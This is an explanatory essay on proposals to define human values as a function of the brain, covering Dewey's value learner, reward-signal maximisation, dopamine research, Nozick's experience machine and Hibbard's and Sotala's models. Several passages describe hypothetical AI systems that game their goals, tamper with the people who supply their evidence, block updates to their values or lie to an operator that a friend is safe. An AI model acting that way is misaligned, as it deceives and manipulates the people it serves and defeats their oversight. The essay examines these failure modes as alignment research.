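# Defining human values as a function of human brains

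## What it means to define human values as a function of the brain

An artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues goals needs some definition of which outcomes are better than others. In one family of proposals, designers derive that definition from human beings. They write a rule that takes the human brain, or the behaviour it produces, as input and returns a ranking of outcomes, rather than writing down what people care about themselves. The AI studies people, applies the rule and acts on the result. The rule is a function in the mathematical sense, and "human values" means whatever the function returns.

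Proposals of this kind differ on whether the rule should be based on the brain's reward circuitry, the concepts a person thinks with, the choices they make, or the verdict they would reach after long reflection. In all of these proposals, the rule may give sensible results while the AI is weak and knows little about people, but a disastrous result once the AI understands the brain completely and can act on what it knows.

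### Why a rule and not a list

The philosopher William Frankena compiled a list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. In *Complexity of value*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the list to argue that no short program can specify what people want. On this argument, the items do not reduce to one another, even though freer people, for example, are often happier. An AI that could make only small changes might well promote freedom for the sake of happiness. A powerful AI that aimed only at happiness would have no such reason, because it could produce more happiness by keeping a vast number of brains at maximum happiness.

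Yudkowsky imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. When the programmer objects that relationships ought to be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. None of the programmer's answers follows from the earlier ones, so the explanation keeps growing. Leaving something out may also lose much of the value, and a definition that covered everything except the need for a conscious being to live the good life might produce none at all. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no general proof that every simple formula fails. The argument relies on the length of Frankena's list and on past failures to reduce values to something simpler.

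A rule for reading human values off human brains could be short even if a full description of those values would be long, just as the instruction "copy the directory in the hall" is far shorter than the telephone directory itself. People cannot even talk about a value that nothing in their brains points to, as Yudkowsky observes in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, so all the detail needed to specify human values must already be in human brains. In its most ambitious form, the rule would take a full description of the material universe, including people, and return what is valuable. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason to expect such rules to be long, at least for limited tasks, but wrote in 2017 that nobody had proposed a satisfactory one even in principle. Some of the most explicit formal attempts have been made since then.

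### Utility, reward, value and policy

These proposals use four technical terms that people conflate in ordinary speech. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, which an agent tries to maximise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes it as the formal measure of value in AI, decision theory and economics. A reward signal is a moment-by-moment quantity that a learning system, such as a brain, uses to reinforce what it has just done. A value function is the learner's estimate of the future reward it can expect from a situation. A policy specifies what an agent would do after any sequence of observations.

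When someone walks to a bakery, their reward signal jumps at the first bite. Their value function is already high at the street corner, where the smell of bread predicts the bite. Their policy includes turning back if it rains, even on a day when it stays dry. They may also hope the bakery will outlive them. A utility function can assign that outcome a high number, although their brain will never receive a reward for it.

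Whether people have utility functions is disputed, partly because human choices are often inconsistent. Austin Spizzirri (2025) goes further in *The Specification Trap*, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure. If that is right, no single ranking of outcomes exists for a function to return, and assuming one is "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that if every possible course of action is ranked, there is some utility function that the best one maximises. This holds even if people behave inconsistently, but it presupposes the ranking that Berlin denied exists, so the two positions disagree about the structure of value rather than about how people behave.

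### Dewey's value learner

The standard formal starting point comes from Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey argued against simply training an agent on rewards, because the agent may end up maximising the rewards instead of the things they were meant to track. As *Value learning* quotes the proposal, the designers give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" together with probabilities over them. The agent then scores each available action *a*:

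score(*a*) = Σ over *h* of P(*h* | past, *a*) × [ Σ over *U* of P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*) ]

Here *h* is a complete history of everything the agent sees and does, and *U* is one candidate utility function. For each action, the agent considers every history that might follow, paired with every candidate. For each pair, it multiplies the probability of the history, the probability of the candidate given that history, and the utility the candidate assigns to the history. It then adds up these products and takes the action with the highest total.

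*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the scheme with a drone that can bring someone a sandwich at work or at home. The correct utility function depends on where the person is. Suppose there are two candidates, each worth 1 for delivery to its own address and 0 otherwise, and a rule that assigns 95% probability to the "work" candidate when the drone sees the person at the office. Flying to the office then scores 0.95 and flying to the house scores 0.05. If the rule instead assigns 95% to "home" after the same sighting, the drone does the same arithmetic and delivers the sandwich to an empty house. Further sightings at the office make it more confident in the wrong utility function. The scheme therefore depends on P(*U* | *h*), the rule that links observations to utility functions, which Dewey's formula does not specify.

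A rule like this, which specifies the correct utility function given the facts, is a meta-utility function. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky gives a deliberately arbitrary example: eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. An agent with that rule has a motive to study history. If no observation could ever settle who shot whom, the agent would behave as though it had one fixed utility function, a weighted average of the two. *Ideal target* uses that phrase for the utility function that remains after the agent has taken in all the evidence it can reach. A fixed rule thus determines which utility function an uncertain AI will end up with, and according to one argument, the AI will stop deferring to people once it has learned what it can from them.

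Another problem arises if the AI can influence the evidence. Suppose one utility function is correct if a future signal reads 1 and another is correct if it reads 2. Yudkowsky points out that the AI then gains by setting the signal to whichever value makes its task easier. If the signal comes from a person, the AI would set it by changing that person. Forbidding the AI to affect people would not solve this, because even asking a question affects the person who answers it.

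Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a Model of Human Values*, objected that Dewey's formula gives the designers and the AI no criteria for judging whether a candidate utility function is correct. Sotala wrote that a definition of one person's values should be useful for building safe AI, fit the findings of psychology and neighbouring sciences, make testable predictions and explain how values drive behaviour. It should also cover inner conflict (an addict who wants the drug and wants not to want it), values that change over time, and new situations. For example, the arrival of aircraft forced American law to decide whether landowners owned the sky above their land.

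Sotala applied his list of requirements to a model by Can Eren Sezener, which identifies a person's values with the hidden reward-generating program that best explains their actions. The model fills Dewey's blank with an equation, though no computer could evaluate it exactly. But it assumes a single unchanging reward function, so it can't account for the addict or for people whose values change. Most of Sotala's requirements test whether a model describes people accurately, so a model could meet nearly all of them and still lead to terrible results if a sufficiently powerful AI maximised it.

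### Why more knowledge does not repair a wrong function

Suppose a rule scores an evening by how often a person says "I am satisfied". A lonely evening at home scores 2 and dinner with friends scores 8. The person would rank the two evenings the same way, so an AI that can only choose between them appears to have the right goal. But if the AI later becomes able to force the person to repeat the sentence all night, that evening scores 1,000, and the rule ranks it far above dinner with friends.

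Forced repetition is a perverse optimum, which is an outcome that scores highest under the definition as written but that the people who wrote the definition would reject. The rule did not change when this outcome appeared. The score had matched the person's judgement only because the options on which the two would differ were unavailable.

Making the AI better informed would not correct this mistake. An AI has full information when it knows everything relevant about the brain and the world, so that no further evidence could correct its goal. Such an AI would know that the person hates every minute of the repetition, but it would also know that the rule counts sentences and gives hatred no weight. More knowledge would correct factual errors, such as a guess that dinner would score 5, but not the choice of what to count. It would also make the problem worse in one respect, because the AI would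 be more likely to find the option that scores 1,000.

Dewey's kind of uncertainty does not fix the rule either. The AI could give equal probability to the sentence count and to the person's own judgement, and have a rule under which no evidence could favour one over the other.

| Evening | Sentence count | Person's own judgement | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone at home | 2 | 2 | 2 |
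| Dinner with friends | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Forced repetition | 1,000 | −100 | 450 |

Forced repetition still wins, but if the person's judgement had been −1,100, the average would have been −50 and dinner would have won. Ordinary evenings provide no evidence about which figure is right. A scan of the person's brain might, if the rule includes a way to turn a scan into a number.

A real example of this pattern is the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent machine to produce as much of it as possible. Nate Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains that the machine would best achieve this goal by making huge numbers of easy-to-make animatronic figures, each as small as possible while still being recognised as happy. Hibbard's goal did not specify the size or moral worth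 of the things that looked happy, and an optimiser tends to push whatever its goal leaves out to an extreme. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Adding restrictions to such a goal seldom helps, because the machine can look for another way to satisfy it. If the designers require real humans, the machine can drug those humans, and if drugs are forbidden, it can stimulate their pleasure centres directly. Designers also cannot count on foreseeing these workarounds. Soares cites an experiment in which a simple evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillating circuit, instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines.

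Spizzirri traces the problem to David Hume's observation that no set of facts entails a conclusion about what ought to be. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and more records of choices will not settle which, because the recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri objects that adding an assumption to settle it only moves the gap between facts and values somewhere else. That is true but less damaging than it sounds, because anyone looking for a function from brains to values has to make a bridging assumption, and a stated assumption can at least be examined for its consequences.

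### Two senses of full information

"Full information" can also refer to what a person knows. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on making the operator's life more pleasant, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may well be happier in the second case. The AI could know everything about the operator's brain, but the operator doesn't know that the friend was abandoned, so a rule based on the approval found in the operator's current brain state will favour the betrayal.

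What the operator would want on learning the truth is a different quantity. It is an idealised judgement, or what a person would conclude with more knowledge, time or reflection. An AI with full information might be able to predict it, but only if the rule requires this and specifies which changes to the person count as improvements. Philosophers have built theories of the good on idealised judgements, and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* recommends basing an AI's goals on such theories.

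### Defining a goal and getting an AI to pursue it

A specification states the behaviour or goal wanted from an AI. Shah's specification problem is to *define* the behaviour people would want, setting aside how to compute it. The definition can therefore be hopelessly impractical. It may require unlimited computing power, or data on how a person would act if placed in any simulated environment with false memories of the life that led there. These allowances remove many practical worries, such as an AI acting before its estimate of the utility function has settled. If a definition fails even with these allowances, better engineering cannot fix it.

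A good definition of human values does not by itself produce an AI that follows it. Soares remarks that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. An AI could likewise understand its designers' intentions perfectly and not be inclined to carry them out. *How to specify an alignment target* therefore treats writing a detailed specification and translating it faithfully into an AI as separate steps. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann (2026) also separates choosing a target from building a system that meets it, and doubts that anyone can guarantee success at either.

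*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) disagrees, arguing that the target and the mechanism cannot always be cleanly separated, so knowing what human values are like may help in building an AI that shares them. That is a good reason to study values before the engineering is done, but we can still ask what a given definition would recommend if an AI followed it.

### Four questions for any proposal

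Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, surveyed what 22 authors in AI safety had written about the nature of human values up to early 2019, and found theories that contradicted one another. Some authors held that values exist inside the brain, hidden from view; others held that values appear only in behaviour such as choice and approval. Seven years later, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) complains that research on aligning AI with human values rarely tries to define them. Where definitions do exist, four questions make them comparable:

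1. What does the function take as its input?
2. Which assumption turns that input into values?
3. What would maximise the result under full information?
4. What do the known repairs cost?

The second question still applies when the input is the brain itself, though it is easy to overlook because a complete scan seems to leave nothing to assume. A commenter on Shah's essay points out that anyone who looks inside the brain still needs to know how to interpret what is there. Interpreting behaviour requires an error model, an assumption about which actions are mistakes and which express what the person wants.

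In the invented example, the input is speech, and the assumption is that people say they are satisfied when, and only when, things are going well for them. An AI could maximise the result by forcing people to repeat that they are satisfied. An obvious repair is to count only sentences spoken freely. The designers must then define "freely" well enough to exclude threats, drugs, bribes and every form of persuasion that an AI with complete knowledge of the brain could devise. That definition may be as hard to write as the list of values the rule was meant to replace.

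## Maximising the brain's reward signal

The simplest function from brains to values scores an outcome by how strongly it activates the brain's reward system, on the assumption that people value whatever their brains reinforce. An AI could in principle measure the firing of neurons, so designers would not have to interpret people's choices or trust their descriptions of themselves. The rule also gives sensible answers in ordinary life, where good food and good company are both rewarding.

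An AI with full information would find more efficient sources of reward. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), suggests that "lots of heroin" or an electric current through the reward centre would best increase the neural correlates of reward in his own brain. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly describes an AI that pursues the goal of making people happy by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. "The reward signal" is also an ambiguous target, because "reward" can refer to several quantities in the brain, and an electrode may raise one without raising the others.

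### Self-stimulation in animals and people

The evidence that animals will activate their own reward systems began with a chance observation. As *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts, the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to where it had earlier received electrical brain stimulation. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, followed this up with 15 rats. They implanted electrodes at different sites and put each rat in a box where pressing a lever sent a current into its brain. On each test day, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. The researchers counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed the lever.

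SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, list the results by electrode site. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, responded in 75–92% of intervals while the lever worked and in 6–21% when it did not. A rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus responded in 4% of intervals either way. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, part of the hearing pathway, never responded while the lever worked, which suggests they disliked the current. Most sites had only one or two rats, so the study is weak evidence about every site except the septal area.

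Later experiments measured how strongly rats sought the stimulation. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported rates of up to 7,000 presses an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. To reach the lever, rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would tolerate for food. When Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) offered rats food only in a chamber where strong stimulation was also available, the rats worked for the stimulation instead of eating, and starved.

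Olds made hungry rats run a maze to reach the lever, to test whether they were pressing it out of some compulsion that took hold in a small box. Their first run took more than 100 seconds on the first day. By the fourth day, the first run took 12 seconds, even though the rats had not yet received any current that day, so they had learned where the stimulation was and went to get it.

The effect depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode further forward pressed the lever about 1,000 times whether it had access for an hour a day or for 24 hours. Satiation of this kind would not protect people from an AI that maximised reward, because an AI with full information could choose a site where satiation does not occur.

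An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, so these experiments could not show which cells mattered. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* describes a more selective method, using mice whose neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, carried a light-sensitive protein. Pressing one lever switched on a laser for five seconds, while the other lever did nothing. The mice quickly came to prefer the laser lever and showed no sign of satiety. Control mice without the protein did not learn to press for the light. When the researchers swapped the levers for three of the mice, all three switched their preference.

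The human evidence is much weaker. Schultz (2024) points out in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* that nobody has tested whether people will stimulate their own dopamine neurons in this way. But the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients, and in 1964 reported that stimulating the "septal region" caused varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 of them. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Heath's septal region included several structures, and researchers disagree about whether stimulation there gives pleasure or only a craving for more.

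Other doctors tried septal stimulation to treat severe pain. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that one doctor achieved satisfactory relief in only one of six patients, while another achieved partial relief in 12 of 19. Stronger currents gave some patients a feeling of well-being, but a third doctor noted flushing and nausea.

All of these people were ill, and none faced a simple choice between stimulation and an otherwise good life. Heath's experiments also raise serious ethical problems, so researchers cannot responsibly repeat them to check what he found. Many of his subjects were psychiatric patients whose ability to consent was doubtful, and in a case published in 1972 he used stimulation to try to make a gay man heterosexual.

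### The dopamine signal and expected rewards

The laser experiment makes dopamine an obvious candidate for the brain's reward signal. But short bursts of dopamine activity do not track how good a reward is. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes evidence that they follow a formula from machine learning called the temporal-difference error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(current state)

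Here *r* is the reward the learner has just received, *V* is its value function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than the learner expected and negative when they turn out worse.

In the bakery example, suppose the first bite of bread is worth 1, the walker expects nothing after it, and γ is 1. On the first visit, the smell at the street corner predicts nothing, so *V* is 0 there and the bite gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many visits, the smell predicts the bite perfectly, so *V* has risen to 1 and the same bite gives δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The burst now comes when the walker unexpectedly catches the smell, which gives δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the bakery has sold out, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

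Recordings from dopamine neurons show the same pattern. The neurons respond strongly to an unexpected drop of juice, but with training the response moves to the earliest cue that predicts the juice. A rule that counts these responses would therefore assign no value to a reward that arrives as expected. Yet Schultz remarks that he will always go for a good piece of chocolate, even if it is no better than he predicted.

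Schultz argues that this mechanism pushes animals towards ever better rewards. Each pleasant surprise raises the prediction, so the next reward has to be better still to cause the same burst. An AI that maximised the bursts would have an easier option. Suppose someone eats a slice of bread worth 1 at eight every morning, starts with a prediction of 0, and corrects the prediction by half of each error.

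| Morning | Error from the same slice | Error if the AI erases the prediction every night | Reward needed to keep the error at 1 without erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1 | 50.5 |

Over 100 mornings, the same slice produces a total error of about 2. Erasing the person's memory of what breakfast is like raises the total to 100. The AI could reach the same total by improving breakfast until it was worth 50.5, but it would have no reason to do so if it could edit memories.

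Schultz also observes that losses make the next positive error easier to obtain because they lower predictions, and he suggests that economic decline, natural disasters and wars might have this effect. But the AI gains nothing by ruining people in order to delight them afterwards if it counts negative errors in full. In the breakfast example, the errors over any period add up to twice the net rise in the prediction, so a crash followed by a recovery adds zero.

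Measurements of neurons complicate this result. A neuron's activity cannot fall below zero, so it can dip less after a disappointment than it can rise after a pleasant surprise, as *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* explains. Suppose the AI tosses a coin each morning to decide whether the person gets any bread. The prediction averages 0.5, so the average error is +0.5 when the person gets bread and −0.5 when they don't. If the dip shows only half of the disappointment, the AI records +0.5 and −0.25, so it scores higher by giving bread at random than by giving it every morning.

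Designers could correct this by measuring how long the neurons stay quiet as well as how far their activity drops. That would not deal with memory erasure, which lowers the prediction without causing disappointment, or with a laser that makes the neurons fire regardless of what the person expected.

### Wanting and liking

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Kent Berridge (2018) argues that the electrodes may have caused little pleasure, even in rats that pressed a lever thousands of times an hour. He and Terry Robinson developed an account that separates "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it, from "liking", the pleasure of receiving it. Berridge puts both words in quotation marks because he means brain processes that can occur without the conscious feelings that usually go with them. On this account, dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking".

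Several findings support the distinction between wanting and liking. Rats given free stimulation through reward electrodes began to eat, drink or mate, as though the current had given them an appetite. Psychiatric patients with similar electrodes felt sudden urges for sex or drink. In another study, people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions at doses too low to feel. Conversely, many patients with schizophrenia rate the pleasure of ice cream as highly as other people do, but have little motivation to seek pleasant things.

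Perhaps the best human evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease who take newer drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Berridge reports that at least 15% of these patients develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, especially at high doses. The affected patients do not seem to enjoy the activities more than before, and the compulsions typically decline when doctors reduce the dose.

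An AI that maximised "wanting" would thus fill people with cravings. If satisfying a craving made it fade, the AI would have a reason to leave it unsatisfied. The designers might respond by counting only desires that people fulfil. But *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that an AI could score higher on this measure by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a society that catered to their current desires. Current desires conflict, both within and between people, and a desire to lie still is easy to satisfy for everyone at once.

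Pleasure is a more plausible thing to value. Researchers measure "liking" in rats by recording their facial expressions, since rats, monkeys and human infants react to sweet tastes in similar ways. With this method they have found "hedonic hotspots", small areas of the brain that amplify pleasure. A hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and Berridge estimates that it would be about a cubic centimetre in a person. Injecting a hotspot with certain chemicals, such as opioids, can double or triple a rat's "liking" reactions to sweetness. Dopamine does not have this effect. Researchers are still finding hotspots, and *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* reports the most recent one.

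The hotspots seem to add what *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* calls a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. If that is right, an AI could apply the maximum gloss to whichever experience takes the fewest resources to produce, and the person would be as pleased with a bare floor as with anything else.

### Reward without people

A rule that counts activity in hotspots gives the AI no reason to go on keeping people alive, because most of the brain lies outside them. An adult brain is roughly 1,300 cubic centimetres. If a working pleasure network needed ten hotspots of one cubic centimetre each, the same volume of tissue could hold about 130 networks. An AI that could grow and sustain the tissue would choose these networks over a single person, whose brain also needs room for memory, language and sight.

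If the rule counts any circuit that works as a reward signal, including a digital one, the AI does not need tissue. It could make the tiny, highly rewarded programs that the AI in Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests.

The rule refers to a neural correlate of pleasure, which is whatever activity accompanies pleasure in an intact human brain, so it would count that activity in a piece of tissue in a dish even if the tissue feels nothing. To exclude the dish, the designers would have to specify which activity someone actually feels. This is difficult even in healthy people, because the brain can apparently react positively without the person feeling any better. In an experiment Berridge describes, researchers showed thirsty volunteers happy faces too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers then poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered to pay more for it than volunteers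 who had seen neutral faces, but their reports of their own mood did not change.

The designers could instead restrict the rule to living people and to reward from ordinary causes. They would then have to define "ordinary", which raises the same difficulty as defining speech given "freely". Schultz faces a small version of this problem when he defines the rewards that animals maximise. He includes money but leaves out addictive drugs because, he says, they "hijack" the reward system without clearly benefiting the individual. The exclusion is sensible, but no measurement of dopamine could justify it, because it relies on a separate idea of what is good for someone.

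### Whether people would choose it

This assumes that the people who wrote the rule would reject these outcomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick offered the best-known argument that they would. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they wanted for the rest of their life. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and believe that everything was really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to use it, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, such as whether they have really written a novel.

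Survey experiments suggest that these refusals depend partly on how the question is put. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. If a preference for reality explained Nozick's result, most of them should have chosen to leave. Only about half did when told nothing about their real life, and a large majority chose to stay when told that they were really in prison. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were more willing to take a pill with the same effect than to be connected to a machine. Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine therefore seems to come from attachment to one's present life and distrust of the equipment. But contact with reality still matters to many people, since many of De Brigard's students gave up a pleasant life for an unknown one.

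A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, has a stronger reply, which is that people can be wrong about what is good for them. Berridge's work shows that the brain's system for wanting things is separate from its system for enjoying them. Someone might therefore refuse the machine because it does not attract them, even though they would be better off inside it. If so, their refusal reflects their motivation and leaves open whether pleasure is the only good.

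This is a reasonable defence of hedonism as a theory of well-being, but it gives weaker support to the proposal to define human values by the reward signal. The proposal is meant to identify what people value, and the hedonist's reply allows that people value things other than pleasure, perhaps mistakenly. The reply also supports only the version of the rule that counts felt pleasure, since a hedonist has no reason to welcome a future full of dopamine bursts or unsatisfied cravings. Some hedonists would agree that the rule leads to a universe of tiny, blissful minds but deny that this outcome is bad.

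In the online discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, contributors try to explain why a brain that learns from reward would resist direct stimulation. One suggests that our values are strategies the brain learned because they led to reward in the past, and that stimulation would make those strategies useless. Another objects that avoiding stimulation may be a good way to get reward in the long run, since a person who did nothing but enjoy an electrode would be vulnerable. The first replies that this would still not look like a success even if an AI guaranteed the pleasure for ever. If values are learned representations distinct from reward, a different kind of proposal is to look for those representations in the brain.

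The timing of the question also matters. A person who has never had an electrode may refuse one, but might fight to keep it after an hour of use. Both reactions come from the same brain, so a rule that takes the brain as its input has to specify which one counts.

### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the earlier reaction should count. He compares the AI's situation to that of a man holding a syringe of an addictive drug. The man knows that as an addict he would neglect his health, family and work. He cares about these things now, so he puts the syringe down, even though his future self would want the drug.

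Hibbard starts from a rule that scores a possible future by asking how the people in it would rate their own lives, on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI could raise this score by operating on people's brains until they gave everything a 1. Hibbard recognises this as the flaw in his 2001 proposal. His repair changes whose rating counts. In simplified notation, the two rules are:

Original score(future) = average over people of *U*(person in that future, future)

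Repaired score(future) = average over people of *U*(person now, future)

Here *U* is the rating that the person named first gives to the future named second. Suppose that in one future everyone has electrodes, and in another everyone has better health and more free time. People with electrodes would rate their lives at 1.0, but people today would rate that future at 0.05. The healthier future gets 0.7 from the people who live in it and 0.8 from people today. The original rule selects the electrodes by 1.0 to 0.7, and the repaired rule selects better health by 0.8 to 0.05. Under the repaired rule, changing people's brains doesn't help the AI, because the ratings come from brains as they were before it acted.

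To obtain the ratings, the AI first uses observation to build a detailed model of the world and everyone in it. It then simulates each person as they are now and lets the simulated person explore the sights and sounds of a possible future before rating it with a number. The list of people is fixed in advance, so the AI cannot improve the average by creating people who are easy to please. Anyone the model predicts will be dead at the time of judgement counts as 0 instead of being left out of the average, so the AI does not gain by killing people who give low ratings.

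The repair removes the incentive to tamper with people's ratings, but it loses what made the original proposal attractive. By measuring neurons, the designers were supposed to avoid worrying about whether people judge well. They must now worry about this, because the function uses a person's verdict on a future they have been shown, rather than a measurement of reward, and assumes that the verdict expresses their values. Hibbard accepts that visualising a future is less accurate than living in it, but expects that people would on the whole recognise a catastrophe when they saw one. However, the simulated person sees only a short period at the end of each future, and the AI supplies the display, so outcomes built to impress a judge remain a danger.

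Fixing the time of judgement creates another difficulty, because people's values change. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to keep serving our old values, just as few people today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore has the AI update its model of people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. But an AI that maximises today's ratings may expect an update to make it pursue something else, which gives it a reason to block the update. Hibbard tries to prevent this by building the updates into the agent's definition, so that they are not actions it can choose. He later proposes a design in which the AI models itself to keep this arrangement stable.

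Even if the updates are secure, the AI may benefit from controlling the values they record. An AI that judges the next century by today's values would do better by those values if people never changed their minds, because its future versions would then keep pursuing the same things. The repaired rule may therefore reward the AI for keeping people as they are, whereas the original rule rewarded it for making them easy to please. More frequent updates would shorten the time that any one set of values guides the AI, but each update would draw on the opinions of people whom the AI had already influenced, and no one could tell from the rating alone which opinions they had reached for themselves.

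## Reading values from representations inside the brain

A person's rating of a possible future shows what they concluded about it, but not what they care about or why. Several researchers have tried to define values by what the brain has learned to represent as good. The AI would still examine the brain, but it would look for the things a person has come to care about instead of measuring reward. This definition can include values that will never bring the person any reward, such as wanting a favourite bakery to stay open after they die.

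### Concepts that carry feelings

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) defines human values as concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person has come to value for their own sake. A child comforted by several relatives might form a concept of being looked after, and keep valuing it even when no particular comfort follows. Each concept carries some affect, a positive or negative feeling. The definition assumes that this affect encodes at least part of the brain's value function, its estimate of future reward.

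Sotala argues that a reinforcement learner rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to recognise which situations offer similar prospects of reward. He therefore expects brains to form concepts that group situations in this way. He cites a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari video games at about the level of a professional games tester. In *Space Invaders*, the program represented two screens similarly if they had similar value, even when they looked different, and it separated screens that looked alike but differed in value.

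Emotion research suggests how the brain might store this information. A value function has to change with the body's needs, as affect does. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but rats deprived of salt want and like them, and they start wanting them before they have tasted any salt in that state. A value function also has to spread value from an event to the situations that lead to it. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest one.

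For moral values, Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons afterwards. Haidt described a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people immediately say this was wrong. Some cite the risk of birth defects, although the contraception makes that risk very small. According to Sotala, people react this way because the concept of incest already carries strong negative affect.

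These findings suggest that affect behaves much as a value function should, but it may not capture everything people value. Sotala acknowledges that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas, which his account would not have predicted. He also focuses on what people like, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and brain scans could not confirm it because it is a decision about which of the brain's motives should count as values.

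### What choices leave out

Sotala looks inside the brain because he thinks the economists' definition of preference reveals too little. It depends only on which option a person would choose, not why. In an experiment called "Less Is More", children saw one tray with five treats and another with two, and received the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats even though they understood the rule. Someone who looked only at their choices would think they wanted fewer treats.

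Ignoring people's reasons also makes it hard to apply old values to new circumstances. When aircraft arrived, the US Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the decision made sense because it allowed air travel while doing landowners little harm. An AI that knew only that landowners preferred to control the sky above their land could not have reached that conclusion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that preferences miss much of the meaning of human values.

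Sotala's own definition accounts only partly for inner conflict. It can represent an addict's wish to quit as negative affect attached to the concept of being a drug user, but Sotala concedes that it does not fully explain why the addict takes the drug anyway.

### A learning brain and its innate drives

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how a brain might acquire such values. The essay is part of a series that Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, first published in 2022 and has since revised. He mainly wants to prevent AI catastrophes and does not try to define human values, but his account predicts what an AI would find if it looked for them.

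Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and produces essentially random outputs early in life. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains responses that the genes specify. It supplies rewards for things such as eating when hungry, and the learning system learns how to get them. The genes cannot attach a reward directly to a concept such as debt, because they don't specify which neurons in the cortex will come to represent it. A goal such as getting out of debt therefore develops from both innate drives and learned concepts.

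In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that even desires for friendship and justice ultimately come from the steering system. He says that MuZero, a program that learns from rewards, would act randomly for ever and never start fighting for justice if its reward were always zero. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and sociable behaviour, and others that coordinate aggression. These are good reasons to think that a brain without innate drives would not care about justice. But people may value justice for its own sake, since on Sotala's account a concept can keep its appeal after the original reward has gone.

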